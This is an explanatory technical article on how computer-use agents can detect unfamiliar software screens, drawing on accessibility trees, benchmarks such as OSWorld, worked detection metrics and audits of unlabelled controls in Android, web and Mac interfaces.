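# Detecting unfamiliar interfaces from screenshots and accessibility data

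## What a computer-use agent observes and what counts as unfamiliar

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by clicking, typing and scrolling. Because it uses the same windows a person does, it can do jobs for which no programming interface exists, such as filling in a supplier's web form or moving figures out of an old accounting program. However, it depends on reading each screen correctly, and it will eventually meet a program whose icons, layout or construction differ from anything in its training data. Detecting unfamiliar interfaces means spotting such a screen from the information the agent already receives, early enough that it can slow down before it clicks.

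A computer-use agent observes an interface through screenshots and the accessibility tree. The tree is a structured list of on-screen elements that programs provide for screen readers, the software that reads interfaces aloud to blind people.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a prominent test of desktop tasks, and 75.7% on a version that grades the subgoals along the way. On the successor test, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% with partial credit for unfinished tasks, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model only has to find the right control in a screenshot.

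### The loop

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's interaction with a computer as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The computer's state includes every open file, setting and window, visible or not. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which consists of the user's instruction together with a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The agent then chooses an action, such as a click or a key press. The computer carries out the action and moves to a new state, which yields the next observation. The cycle ends when the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or when it runs out of steps (15 in the 2024 experiments).

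A computer's state is only partially observable from a screenshot, because two computers in different states can look the same on screen. A screenshot of an open file does not show whether a backup exists, so the agent cannot tell from it how bad a wrong click would be.

In OSWorld, the machine runs each action as a line of Python code, with no pause between choosing and acting. A gate, meaning a check that can stop the agent, make it look again, or hand the decision to a person, would have to be added between those two steps. The scoring does not reward a gate either. Xie and colleagues add three special actions (WAIT, FAIL and DONE) to the mouse and keyboard commands, but none lets the agent ask the user a question. FAIL earns credit only when the task is impossible, so an agent that stops at a doubtful button on a feasible task gets zero, the same as one that presses it and wrecks the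 file.

### Pixels and the tree

A screenshot shows whatever a sighted user could see. OSWorld captures the whole desktop, including the position and shape of the mouse pointer. But a screenshot is only pixels, so the model has to infer that a grey rectangle is a button and that the grey means it is inactive.

The accessibility tree supplies those facts as text. Windows exposes it through UI Automation, macOS through the Accessibility API, Linux through AT-SPI (the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface), and Android through AccessibilityService. Browsers build a tree for every web page, partly from ARIA, a vocabulary of roles and states maintained by the web standards body W3C. Screen readers such as NVDA, VoiceOver and TalkBack have relied on these channels for years. AI agents now use the same data, as Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-Driven Accessibility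 Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*. Google tells website owners on its developer page *Accessibility for agents* that agents use the tree to find interactive elements, and that a missing label can block an agent just as it blocks a blind visitor.

Take a photo editor. Its developer has added a small custom toolbar of three icons above the list of layers, the stacked images that make up a picture. Two overlapping squares duplicate the selected layer. A square with a slash through it deletes the layer. A half-shaded square hides it. None of the icons has a name. The user's instruction is "hide the boat layer". An invented fragment of the editor's tree might look like this:

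```
id   role           name            state      bounds
n1   window         "harbour.img"   active     (0, 0, 1600, 900)
n2     button       "Save"          enabled    (12, 40, 64, 32)
n3     list         "Layers"        enabled    (1400, 170, 180, 400)
n4       item       "Boat"          selected   (1400, 170, 180, 40)
n5     toolbar      ""              enabled    (1400, 120, 104, 32)
n6       button     ""              enabled    (1400, 120, 32, 32)
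n7       button     ""              enabled    (1436, 120, 32, 32)
n8       button     ""              enabled    (1472, 120, 32, 32)
```

The role is the kind of element. The name, short for accessible name, is the text a screen reader uses to announce the element, and it comes from the visible text or from a description the developer supplies. The state records whether the element is active, selected, disabled and so on. The bounds give its left edge, top edge, width and height in pixels, and the indentation shows which element contains which. Nodes n6, n7 and n8 are unlabelled controls, meaning they need an accessible name but have none, so a blind user moving through this toolbar hears "button" three times. Ramineni and colleagues say unlabelled buttons are common even in web applications that follow the ARIA standard.

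The tree may also have no node for a custom-drawn control, which the program paints itself. A long tree can contain more text than a model can take in. Ramineni and colleagues describe a web agent whose builders cut every tree to a fixed length before passing it to the model, so the model doesn't see a button near the end of a long page, even if the button is properly named. They also report, from earlier work on agents, that fetching the tree takes time and that the delay adds up over a long task. This delay is one reason some developers have built agents that work from pixels alone.

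### Two ways to click

An agent that works from pixels outputs the coordinates of a point on the screen. To press the hide icon, it would output something like `click(1488, 136)`, the centre of n8. Getting from "hide the boat layer" to that point is called grounding. The agent may choose the wrong icon, or choose the right one but click outside it. The delete icon is 36 pixels to the left of the hide icon, so either error could press delete instead.

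An agent that works from the tree names an element instead, for example `activate(n8)`, and the operating system or browser presses that element, so the click cannot land 36 pixels off. But the agent still has to choose a node, and in the tree the three buttons differ only in their node number and position, so an agent with no other information has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one.

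Many systems combine the screenshot with the accessibility tree. They may use the element bounds in the tree to choose which part of the screenshot to examine more closely, or draw a number over each element in the screenshot and have the model answer with a number (a technique known as Set-of-Mark). When Xie and colleagues gave 2024 models the tree or the numbered elements in addition to the screenshot, the effect varied by model, and the extra information could help or mislead.

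The effect of a missing name depends on how the agent clicks. An agent that reads only the tree has almost no way to choose among three nameless buttons, while an agent that reads only pixels is unaffected because it would never have received the names. A gate could still check the tree and treat missing names as a warning about the screen. This would help only if missing names tend to occur on screens where a pixel-reading model has trouble, which is an empirical question.

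### Poorly described, new, or easy to get wrong

People use "unfamiliar interface" loosely for three different things.

Poor description is a property of the software alone, so anyone can check for it by listing the unnamed controls in the tree, without running an agent. Novelty depends on both the screen and the training data of a particular model, so the same screen can be new to one agent and routine for another. The chance of a mistake also depends on the instruction, because "save the file" is easy in the photo editor and "hide the boat layer" is not. Random variation matters too, because agents sample their actions. As D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, the same agent with the same screen and task will do different things on different runs.

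Each of these can occur without the others:

- A popular video site has a magnifying-glass button with no accessible name. The description is poor, but the site is in everyone's training data, and an agent that reads pixels will press the right button practically every time.
- A clinic installs a booking program that came out last month. It has four large buttons, all with visible text and proper names, and one of them reads "Book appointment". The program is new to the agent and hard to get wrong.
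- A well-known calendar shows a month as a grid, with the first days of the next month in grey at the bottom. Every cell has its full date as its accessible name. An agent that has met thousands of such grids clicks the wrong "1". The screen is neither new nor badly described.

The photo editor combines all three. Its icons have no names, its toolbar appears nowhere else, and the square with a slash looks a lot like the "hidden" symbol in other programs. An agent that assumes the square means "hide" deletes the boat, and if it then saves and closes the file, it can't get the boat back.

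If the developer adds the names "Duplicate layer", "Delete layer" and "Hide layer", the description is repaired, but the toolbar is as new as it was before. An agent that reads the accessibility tree will now rarely make a mistake, while an agent that reads only pixels receives the same picture and runs the same risk. A gate based on missing names would therefore stop an agent at the harmless magnifying glass but let it go ahead in the calendar.

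### Judging novelty without the training data

An interface that is new to a model is called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it differs markedly from the model's training data. Applying the term strictly would require comparing the interface with that data, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the data included screenshots of a given photo editor.

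Researchers therefore use proxies for unfamiliarity. They can choose programs released after the model's training data ends, choose software built with rare toolkits, or alter a well-known program by swapping its icons or moving its menus. They can also use a public collection of screenshots as a stand-in for the training data and measure how far a new screen lies from it using embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model internally represents its inputs. All of these proxies can mislead. For example, a program released last week may copy the layout of many older ones, and a twenty-year-old warehouse system may never have appeared in a public screenshot.

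Test results are also an unreliable proxy, because an agent can succeed on a program without knowing how to read it. D'Oro and colleagues at Meta recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a frontier model on tasks it had solved, then replayed the recordings with a script that never received a screenshot. The script solved 71.1% of OSWorld, compared with 70.6% for the model.

OSWorld resets every task to the same starting state, so a sequence of actions that worked once will work again, apart from small glitches. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds and gives a usable recording is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task the model solves 40% of the time, five tries give a recording with a probability of about 92%. With enough tries, a script that replays these recordings without any screen input can get arbitrarily close to a perfect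 score on any fixed test whose tasks the model can solve at least occasionally.

The same team built DigiWorld, a test based on 15 mobile apps whose contents, visual theme and starting screen vary from run to run. The script's score fell to 6.9% on this test, while the model scored 45.7%. The model was evidently using the screen in some way that the script could not. But a high score on a fixed test may still be partly due to the model having seen the test's solutions during training, and outsiders can't tell how much. The gap between the model's 70.6% on OSWorld and 45.7% on DigiWorld also doesn't measure how much novelty lowers its score, because the two tests use different tasks.

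### Measuring a warning sign

A novelty score is meant to rise as an input becomes less like the training data, and an error score is meant to rise with the chance that the agent's next action is wrong. Using either score as a gate requires choosing a threshold above which the gate fires.

This example uses ten invented screens to show how researchers grade such scores. It assumes the training data can be inspected, which usually isn't possible, so the second column is known for certain.

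| Screen | Training data | Novelty score | Next click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save dialog | familiar | 0.10 | right |
| Calendar grid | familiar | 0.15 | wrong |
| Video site, unnamed search icon | familiar | 0.20 | right |
| Warehouse stock program | unfamiliar | 0.30 | wrong |
| Spreadsheet | familiar | 0.35 | right |
| Photo editor | unfamiliar | 0.55 | wrong |
| Webmail in a dark theme | familiar | 0.60 | right |
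| Clinic booking program | unfamiliar | 0.70 | right |
| Microscope controls | unfamiliar | 0.80 | right |
| Theatre lighting desk | unfamiliar | 0.90 | wrong |

The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector's score ranks a random unfamiliar screen above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Five unfamiliar and five familiar screens make 25 pairs. The warehouse program ranks above three of the familiar screens, the photo editor above four, and each of the other three unfamiliar screens above all five. The detector therefore orders 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.88, which looks like a good result.

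FPR95, a more practical measure, is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. FPR stands for false positive rate, where a "positive" is a verdict of familiar. With only five familiar screens, the threshold has to accept all of them, since four would be just 80%. It therefore has to sit at 0.60, the score of the dark webmail. Two of the five unfamiliar screens, the warehouse program and the photo editor, score below that and are wrongly accepted, so the FPR95 is 40%. The photo editor scores low because most of its window looks like any other photo editor's, and three small icons hardly change the score.

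The same novelty score can also be tested on how well it picks out wrong clicks. The agent made four wrong clicks and six right ones, which gives 24 pairs. Among the screens with wrong clicks, the calendar scores higher than one of the screens with right clicks, the warehouse program higher than two, the photo editor higher than three and the lighting desk higher than all six. That is 12 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.5. The score therefore does no better than chance, even though the agent errs on three of its five unfamiliar screens and only one of its five familiar ones. An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which two classes it compares, and a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar screens is not evidence that the score can detect mistakes.

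An error score predicts the last column directly. It might be based on the model's stated confidence in a click, or on how often its choices disagree when it chooses several times. A perfect score would rank the four wrong clicks above the six right ones, and it would rate the clinic program as safe even though that program is as new as the lighting desk.

A gate on the novelty score with a threshold of 0.60 would fire on the clinic program, the microscope and the lighting desk. It would prevent one mistake and miss three, including the deleted boat. The other two stops would be false alarms, because the agent would have got those steps right.

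The trade-off is worse in real use because mistakes are rare, which AUROC does not take into account. For example, if an agent takes 1,000 steps and 20 of them are wrong, a gate that catches half of the wrong steps and fires on a tenth of the right ones will prevent 10 mistakes and raise 98 false alarms.

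## Audits of interface data: how often controls have no name

A missing name is the easiest warning sign to check. How useful it is to a gate depends on how common missing names are and whether they are more common in programs the agent has never seen.

Accessibility researchers have counted missing names in thousands of apps. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) made the same kind of count for the screens from which computer-use agents learn. They audited two large collections of Android screens captured with their accessibility trees. Rico (2017) holds 66,261 screens crawled from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl (2024) holds recordings of people carrying out written instructions on a phone, with the tree captured at every step. The audit used ten of AndroidControl's twenty published files, which contain 7,623 recorded tasks and 49,822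 screens. Together the two collections supplied 17,373,614 interface elements.

### Which elements need a description

An Android developer names a picture button by filling in its content description field, which never appears on the screen. Most elements in the accessibility tree don't need a content description, so auditors have to decide which do.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first discarded every element that the tree does not mark as visible or that takes up no area. Nearly half of Rico's entries (48.7%) have zero or negative area. This left 2,862,639 elements in Rico and 6,831,063 in AndroidControl. Under their rule, an element needs a description when it meets three conditions:

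- It is not a container, which only groups other elements, or an embedded web page, whose contents do not appear in the tree.
- It shows no text. If it did, a screen reader would announce that text.
- It is an image, or it is something a person can tap, press or type into.

Coverage is the share of these elements that have a description:

coverage = (elements that need a description and have one) ÷ (elements that need a description)

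For Rico that is 89,146 ÷ 502,585, or 17.74%. For AndroidControl it is 837,536 ÷ 1,462,544, or 57.27%.

In the photo editor from the previous section, the rule excludes the window, the toolbar and the list of layers because they are containers, and "Save" and "Boat" because they show text. None of the three icons that remain has a description, so the fragment's coverage is 0 out of 3. The "Save" button is properly named, but it doesn't raise the figure because it isn't counted. Coverage leaves out the many controls that show text, so a coverage of 57.27% doesn't mean that a screen reader is silent on 43% of all controls.

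The rule also counts too many elements as undescribed. An accessibility tree does not record whether an image is decorative, so a background image that needs no name is counted the same way as an unnamed delete button. Every coverage figure in the audit is therefore a lower bound.

To check the rule, the two researchers each classified the same 300 elements by hand, without seeing each other's answers or the program's. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

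κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.96 for the element's role (button, image and so on) and 0.91 for whether it needed a description and had one. The coders agreed on 93.3% of items in the description coding, and a kappa of 0.91 implies that they would have agreed on about a quarter by chance. Eleven of their 20 disagreements were about whether an element was missing a description or didn't need one. The high kappas are good evidence that people can apply the rule consistently, but weaker evidence that it picks out the elements users need named, because the coders wrote the rule themselves.

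### Coverage by kind of control

The rates behind the average differ widely between kinds of element. "Icon-like" elements are tappable images or buttons with no text, so they overlap with the image and button rows. They are the strictest test for missing names, because a tappable picture with no text nearly always needs one. The "text" row covers text elements that respond to a tap but show no text.

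| Elements that need a description | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Icon-like | 33.20% | 62.75% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Text | 4.09% | 45.52% |
| Other | 26.63% | 38.91% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, have names least often in both corpora. Missing names matter here because an agent that types a bank account number into the wrong field may cause more harm than one that opens the wrong menu. The figure exaggerates the problem, though, because a screen reader can also take a field's name from its hint text, the grey prompt inside an empty box. Counting hints as names raises AndroidControl's input coverage to 30.99% (Rico did not record hints). A separate label beside the field can also supply a name, but such labels were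 not counted in the audit.

Android's guidance also discourages descriptions on some of these controls. *Accessible or Not?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the defects that Google's accessibility checker reports, including editable text fields that have a content description. A screen reader may announce the description instead of what the user has typed. A developer who follows Google's advice will therefore leave the description blank, which lowers the app's coverage. This reason does not apply to checkboxes and switches, but the audit does not report them separately.

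A description may also be useless. If the photo editor's developer had typed "button" as the description of all three icons, coverage would rise from 0% to 100%, but the descriptions wouldn't help an agent that reads the tree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted descriptions that name only the type of element ("image", "button"), repeat its internal identifier, or consist of a single character or a bare number. These placeholders make up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. Treating them as missing lowers coverage slightly, to 15.92% in Rico and 56.15% in AndroidControl. Their keyword search can't catch a fluent but wrong description, such as "Hide layer" on the delete icon, which would be worse for an agent than no description.

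### Two datasets, not two dates

Rico and AndroidControl differ in more than age, so the audit does not show that Android developers tripled their coverage in seven years. Rico is a broad crawl of free apps. AndroidControl covers 833 apps that its builders chose because people could carry out tasks in them, and such apps are probably better maintained. The two teams also captured their screens by different methods on different versions of Android.

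Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ruled out several explanations for the 39.5-point gap. When they drew whole apps at random, rather than single elements, coverage stayed between 17.14% and 18.37% for Rico and between 55.65% and 58.86% for AndroidControl, so a few unusual apps don't explain it. Rico records more detail about each element's type, but using that detail raises its coverage only to 19.36%. The datasets do differ, but it is impossible to tell from them how much of the difference is due to time.

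Earlier audits suggest that Rico was typical of its period. In *Unblind Your Apps*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran an automated explorer through apps from Google Play and found 10,408 that contained image-based buttons. Of the 820,962 buttons, 66.54% had no description, and 77.38% of the apps had at least one button without a description. The remaining 33.46% of buttons had a description, close to the 33.20% of icon-like elements in Rico, a similar category in a separate crawl.

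The 2022 audit by Chen and colleagues is more informative about whether developers repair missing names. They collected 86,767 accessibility issues from 2,270 apps, and missing labels were among the three most common types, along with undersized touch targets and low-contrast text. When they compared successive versions of apps, 96% of the issues remained, whereas a previous study had found that developers fixed 47%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier study's testing tool, which reached only about 40% of an app's screens and did so unevenly, so an issue could seem fixed when the tool had not reached its screen. If the lower repair rate is right, missing names persist through years of updates, so a missing name is not a sign of recent software.

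### The icons people tap

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used AndroidControl's recordings to compare 26,205 elements that people tapped with 3,556,428 other elements on the same screens. The recordings store only the coordinates of each tap, so the researchers had to work out which element lay under each point.

Among icon-like elements, 69.96% of the tapped ones had a description, compared with about 61% of the others, a difference of 9.0 points. When the element counted as tapped on each screen was picked at random instead, a difference of about 5.5 points remained. This part arises because people tapped icons more often on screens whose icons were better described. The other 3.5 points or so come from which icon people tapped within a screen.

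The result depends on comparing elements of the same kind. Among all elements that need a description, tapped ones have one slightly less often than untapped ones (54.14% against 56.88%), but most of the untapped elements are images that can't be tapped. The method for matching taps to elements matters less. Of the taps, 43.71% landed on something that was not itself clickable, and the researchers assigned each of these to the clickable element around it. Excluding these taps reduces the icon difference to 7.4 points.

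Descriptions don't appear on the screen, so they are unlikely to have influenced which icons people chose. More likely, developers take more care to describe the buttons people use most. Either way, a benchmark built from these recordings tests agents on icons that are better described than average.

The effect on scores is probably small. Suppose an agent that reads the tree presses the right icon 90% of the time when the icon has a description and 60% of the time when it doesn't. It would be right on 81% of clicks with the mix of icons people tapped and 78% with the mix they left alone. Its chance of getting all five clicks right in a five-click task would be 35% with the tapped mix and 29% with the untapped mix. The recordings also don't show whether the icons an agent meets in real work are more like the tapped ones or the untapped ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that benchmarks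 report success separately for targets with and without descriptions, which would replace my invented 90% and 60% with measurements.

### Familiar and unseen apps

AndroidControl divides its test recordings by how much they differ from the training recordings. One group resembles the training recordings, and the others involve a task, app or app category that the training recordings lack. If missing names were a sign of novelty, the share of controls with names should be lower in the unseen groups.

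| Test group | Recorded tasks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 364 | 55.17% |
| Unseen task | 401 | 56.26% |
| Unseen category of app | 349 | 56.20% |
| Unseen app | 318 | 54.78% |

Descriptions are missing from 45.22% of the relevant elements in unseen apps and 44.83% in familiar ones, a difference of 0.39 percentage points. A gate that treated each missing description as a sign of a new app would therefore perform practically the same as guessing. For a yes-or-no signal, with ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, or 0.502.

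This result has limits. "Unseen" means absent from AndroidControl's training recordings, and a commercial model may know the same apps well from other data. All the apps come from one selected pool, so the unseen ones don't include the obscure warehouse programs where a gate would be most useful. Groups with equal averages can also have different spreads, so a score computed over whole screens might do a little better than 0.502. Still, anyone who wants to use missing names to detect new apps would need other evidence.

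Missing names also seem to have little to do with an app's popularity. Popular apps are more likely to appear in a model's training data, so if missing names marked unfamiliar apps, they should be rarer in popular ones. In the 2020 audit, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.046 between an app's number of installations and its share of unlabelled image buttons. In Rico, coverage is 19.38% for apps rated below 3.5 stars and 17.61% for apps rated above 4.5.

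The type of app made more difference. In the 2020 audit, more than 70% of photography apps, games and personalisation apps lacked descriptions on over 80% of their image buttons, while about 40% of finance, business, transport and productivity apps lacked them on less than 20%. A gate that counts missing names would therefore fire often in photo editors, even well-known ones, and seldom in new banking apps.

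Unnamed controls are also common on the web. Every year WebAIM, a web accessibility non-profit, runs an automated checker called WAVE on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. Many of these errors don't involve names, and the most widespread is low-contrast text. Hammond's *Global Accessibility Awareness Day* (2026) quotes the survey's breakdown: 51% of the home pages had a form field without a label, 46.3% had a link without text, and 30.6% had a button without text. Because these pages are among the most visited on the web, they are also among the most likely to appear in a model's training data.

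WebAIM (2025) found that 34.2% of form fields lacked a proper label. The share of pages with at least one defect is larger than the share of elements that are defective, so a gate that fires when any control on a page is unnamed will fire much more often than one that checks only the control the agent is about to use.

### Stopping at every unnamed icon

Even the narrower gate would often stop the agent. In AndroidControl, 69.96% of the icons people tapped had a description. If a task involves five icon clicks and each icon's chance of having a description is independent of the others, the chance that all five have one is 0.6996^5, or about 17%. The agent would therefore meet at least one undescribed icon in about 83% of such tasks, and would stop 1.5 times per task on average.

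Icons are not independent, because a developer who describes one icon in an app tends to describe the others. The audit's margins of error reflect this clustering. The interval around AndroidControl's coverage is about twenty times wider when the researchers resample whole apps than when they resample single elements. Clustering lowers the share of tasks that include an undescribed icon from 83%. In the extreme case, where every app has descriptions for either all of its icons or none, only 30% of tasks would include an undescribed icon, but the agent would stop at all five clicks in those tasks. The average is 1.5 stops per task either way.

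Most of those stops would be false alarms. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its icon clicks wrong, and is three times as likely to make a mistake on an undescribed icon as on a described one. It would then get about 3.75% of its clicks on undescribed icons wrong. The gate would catch more than half of the mistakes, but about 96 of every 100 stops would interrupt a correct click. This might be acceptable if the agent only zoomed in and looked again at each stop, but it would be intolerable if the agent had to ask the user each time.

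An unnamed icon may also be easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe buttons from their pictures, and 60.7% of its descriptions exactly matched the developer's. They could test it only on buttons that had descriptions, and those without may be more unusual. But if a small model from 2020 could do this, many undescribed icons are presumably common ones, such as magnifying glasses and shopping baskets.

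### Audits without agents

The threefold error rate in that example is an assumption, because no audit has measured it. These audits count missing names but include no agent runs, so they can't link a missing name to a wrong click.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether poor description goes with longer demonstrations. Recordings with below-median coverage took 5.71 steps on average, and the rest took 5.39. A first statistical model, which adjusted for the number of elements on all the screens visited, seemed to confirm a link, but that adjustment is misleading because longer recordings visit more screens and so accumulate more elements. The link disappeared when they counted only the elements on the first screen inside the app, which the length of the recording could not affect. Higher coverage then changed the expected number of steps by a factor of 0.986, with a 95% interval from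 0.895 to 1.086. The people in the recordings could see the screen and did not need the descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that rely on them.

An audit that starts from the accessibility tree can't count controls that the tree leaves out, and it may count entries that match nothing on the screen. Finding the omitted controls requires comparing the tree with the screenshot. *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021) reports such a comparison at Apple. Workers marked every visible element on 77,637 iPhone screens, and 59% of the screens had at least one element that matched nothing in the accessibility data.

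## Technical reports: controls that never reach the accessibility tree

Most of the evidence about controls missing from the accessibility tree comes from engineers who build computer-use agents, or collect training data for them, and report what their tools failed to find. They explain well why a control can be absent and how software can detect the gap, but they write much less about whether agents make more mistakes when controls are missing.

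### How a button gets into the tree

Windows programmers rarely draw their own Save button. They request one from a toolkit, a library of ready-made controls, and most of the work then happens automatically:

1. The toolkit draws the button and supplies a provider, a piece of code that gives other programs the button's role, name, state and position.
2. The provider links to its parent, to the elements before and after it, and to its own first and last child, as Microsoft's *Implement a Server-Side UI Automation Provider* specifies. These links form the tree.
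3. A screen reader or an agent starts at the window and follows the links, collecting each element's properties.
4. To press the button, the agent calls an operation that the provider offers, and the program responds as it would to a mouse click.

According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Providers Overview*, standard controls in Win32, Windows Forms and Windows Presentation Foundation mostly appear in the accessibility tree with no effort from the programmer. Custom controls need a hand-written provider.

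Web browsers build the accessibility tree from the DOM, the structured list of elements that make up a page (*The Accessibility Capability Boundary*, 2026). An HTML button gets the role "button" and usually takes its name from its text. If a developer instead styles an ordinary block of the page to look like a button and attaches a click handler, the tree may have the text but not the role. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault on Macs, where a screen reader announces a button built from a table cell as a cell.

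### Where the chain breaks

When a program paints a control itself, the control's contents can be missing from the accessibility tree. CODE Magazine advises Windows developers to write an accessibility provider for any control that does its own drawing and handles its own mouse and keyboard input. Without one, Windows records only an empty rectangle.

A web page's canvas element is a blank area that a script paints pixel by pixel, so controls drawn on it may be missing from the accessibility tree. Maps, charts and drawing tools often use a canvas. A game engine usually draws its whole window this way, so its menu buttons are just shapes in a picture. Over remote desktop, the program runs on another computer and only its picture arrives, so an agent on the local computer gets a single element for the viewer. An agent running inside the remote session can still read the program's tree. *UFO2*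 (2025) describes a Windows agent that does this in a remote desktop session on the user's own machine.

Flutter, Google's toolkit for building phone, desktop and web apps from one codebase, draws its entire web interface on a single canvas. A separate layer can translate Flutter's internal description of the interface into elements that a screen reader can use. According to Flutter's *Web accessibility*, this layer is off by default for performance reasons, and a user turns it on by pressing an invisible button named "Enable accessibility". Flutter's *Accessibility technologies* adds that developers can turn it on in code. Once it is on, standard Flutter controls appear in the tree automatically, but developers have to describe custom ones themselves. An agent may therefore find an almost empty tree even on a carefully built Flutter site, and pressing the button would fill it.

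Whether a control appears in the tree also depends on which accessibility interface the agent reads. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that runs on several operating systems, notes that Windows has two, UI Automation and the older Microsoft Active Accessibility. Java programs may need a third, the Java Access Bridge. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collected screens from six platforms to train an open-source agent. On PyCharm and Android Studio, both written in Java, the standard Windows interface returned an incomplete tree, while the Java Access Bridge returned the whole one. An empty or incomplete tree can therefore be the fault of the agent's reader rather than the program.

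### Four signs and how to compute them

A large element with no children and no text can be a sign that controls are missing from the accessibility tree, but it can also be a false alarm. In the photo editor, the pane holding the picture being edited might have bounds (0, 80, 1390, 820), which cover 1,139,800 of the window's 1,440,000 pixels, or 79%. The tree has nothing about what is inside the pane, but the pane contains a photograph of a harbour, and the agent doesn't have to click there to hide a layer. Videos and scanned documents trigger the sign in the same way. Muryn and colleagues used a stricter version for whole programs, counting a Mac program as having no accessibility metadata if its tree is empty or holds only the close, minimise and maximise buttons.

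A detector can count the buttons and other controls whose names are blank. The audits in the previous section did this at scale, and blank names were almost equally common in familiar and unseen apps.

**Unknown class names.** Many trees include a class name, a label that programmers give to a type of element. On Windows it often identifies the toolkit. The main window of a Java program typically has the class SunAwtFrame, and a game built with Unity has UnityWndClass. A builder could list the classes in the training data and score a window by the share of its elements whose class is not on the list. This is the closest of the four signs to a novelty score, but it works poorly on the web, where developers invent class names site by site and nearly every site would look new. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) shows a Linux tree's entry for an upvote button with the class "unbuttonize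 vote__button vote__up". The same entry has the ordinary role "push-button" and the name "Upvote", which the browser took from a tooltip.

**Visible objects with no tree entry.** Run an image model that draws a box around everything in the screenshot that looks like a control, then look for a matching box in the tree. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

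The agent in *UFO2* uses OmniParser-v2, a model that finds controls in screenshots. To avoid listing a control twice, the agent discards any detected box whose intersection over union (IoU) with a control in the accessibility tree exceeds 10%, on a scale where separate boxes score 0% and identical boxes score 100%. It adds the remaining boxes, which are also a list of visible objects that the tree seems to lack, to the things it can click.

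Suppose the photo editor's developer adds a fourth icon, "merge down", and paints it onto the toolbar, so it has no entry of its own in the accessibility tree. The toolbar's bounds are now (1400, 120, 140, 32). The table shows the 10% rule applied to three boxes a detector might draw.

| Detected object | Detected box | Best match in the tree | IoU | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide icon | (1475, 123, 26, 26) | its own button, 32 × 32 | 676 ÷ 1,024 = 0.66 | in the tree (right) |
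| The word "Boat" | (1440, 183, 32, 14) | its row, 180 × 40 | 448 ÷ 7,200 = 0.06 | missing (wrong) |
| Merge icon | (1510, 122, 28, 28) | the toolbar, 140 × 32 | 784 ÷ 4,480 = 0.175 | in the tree (wrong) |

The rule gets two of the three wrong. It reports the "Boat" row as missing because the detector boxed only the word. It doesn't report the one icon that really is missing, because the toolbar around it is small.

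Both errors can be fixed. Comparing detected boxes only with childless elements excludes the toolbar, so the merge icon's IoU falls to 0. Dividing the overlap by the area of the detected box alone raises the score for "Boat" from 0.06 to 1. But with the second fix, anything the program paints over the picture pane counts as matched, because it lies wholly inside a childless element. A builder would also need the blank-area check.

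### How common the gaps are

In tests of the *UFO2* agent on two Windows benchmarks, the 10% rule discarded 27.9% and 56.7% of OmniParser's boxes as duplicates. That leaves 72.1% and 43.3% with no match in the tree, so a gate that fired on any unmatched object would fire on practically every screen. Many of those boxes are probably loose matches like "Boat" or detector errors rather than missing controls. Muryn and colleagues trained their own detector on Mac screens, and only 49.1% of its detections were correct, while it found 43.4% of the controls.

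Checking by eye gives a cleaner count. Muryn and colleagues drew the tree's boxes over screenshots of Mac programs and sorted the programs into three categories. In the "full" category, every element on the screen was in the tree, with the right box and sensible grouping.

| Mac programs | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 most popular free programs | 36.4% | 45.9% | 17.7% |
| Random sample of 452 | 29.4% | 37.8% | 32.7% |

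The introduction to the same paper gives different figures for the random sample (33% full, 27% partial, 40% none) and doesn't explain the difference. All of these figures are optimistic because the check ignored whether elements had descriptions.

Unlike missing names, a missing tree is more common in obscure software. If we treat popular programs as familiar and the random sample as unfamiliar, a missing tree has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.327 − 0.177) ÷ 2, or 0.575, as a sign of unfamiliarity. With the introduction's figures, the AUROC is about 0.61. This is better than the 0.502 for missing descriptions in Android apps but still weak, since the sign would flag more than one in six of the platform's best-known programs as unfamiliar.

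Liu, Xie and colleagues found that several of Apple's built-in Mac utilities, most notably System Settings, draw controls in private layers that have no accessibility tree. In their example, the tree omits the controls in the right-hand pane, where the switches are. System Settings is on every current Mac and has appeared in many tutorials, so it is very likely in a model's training data.

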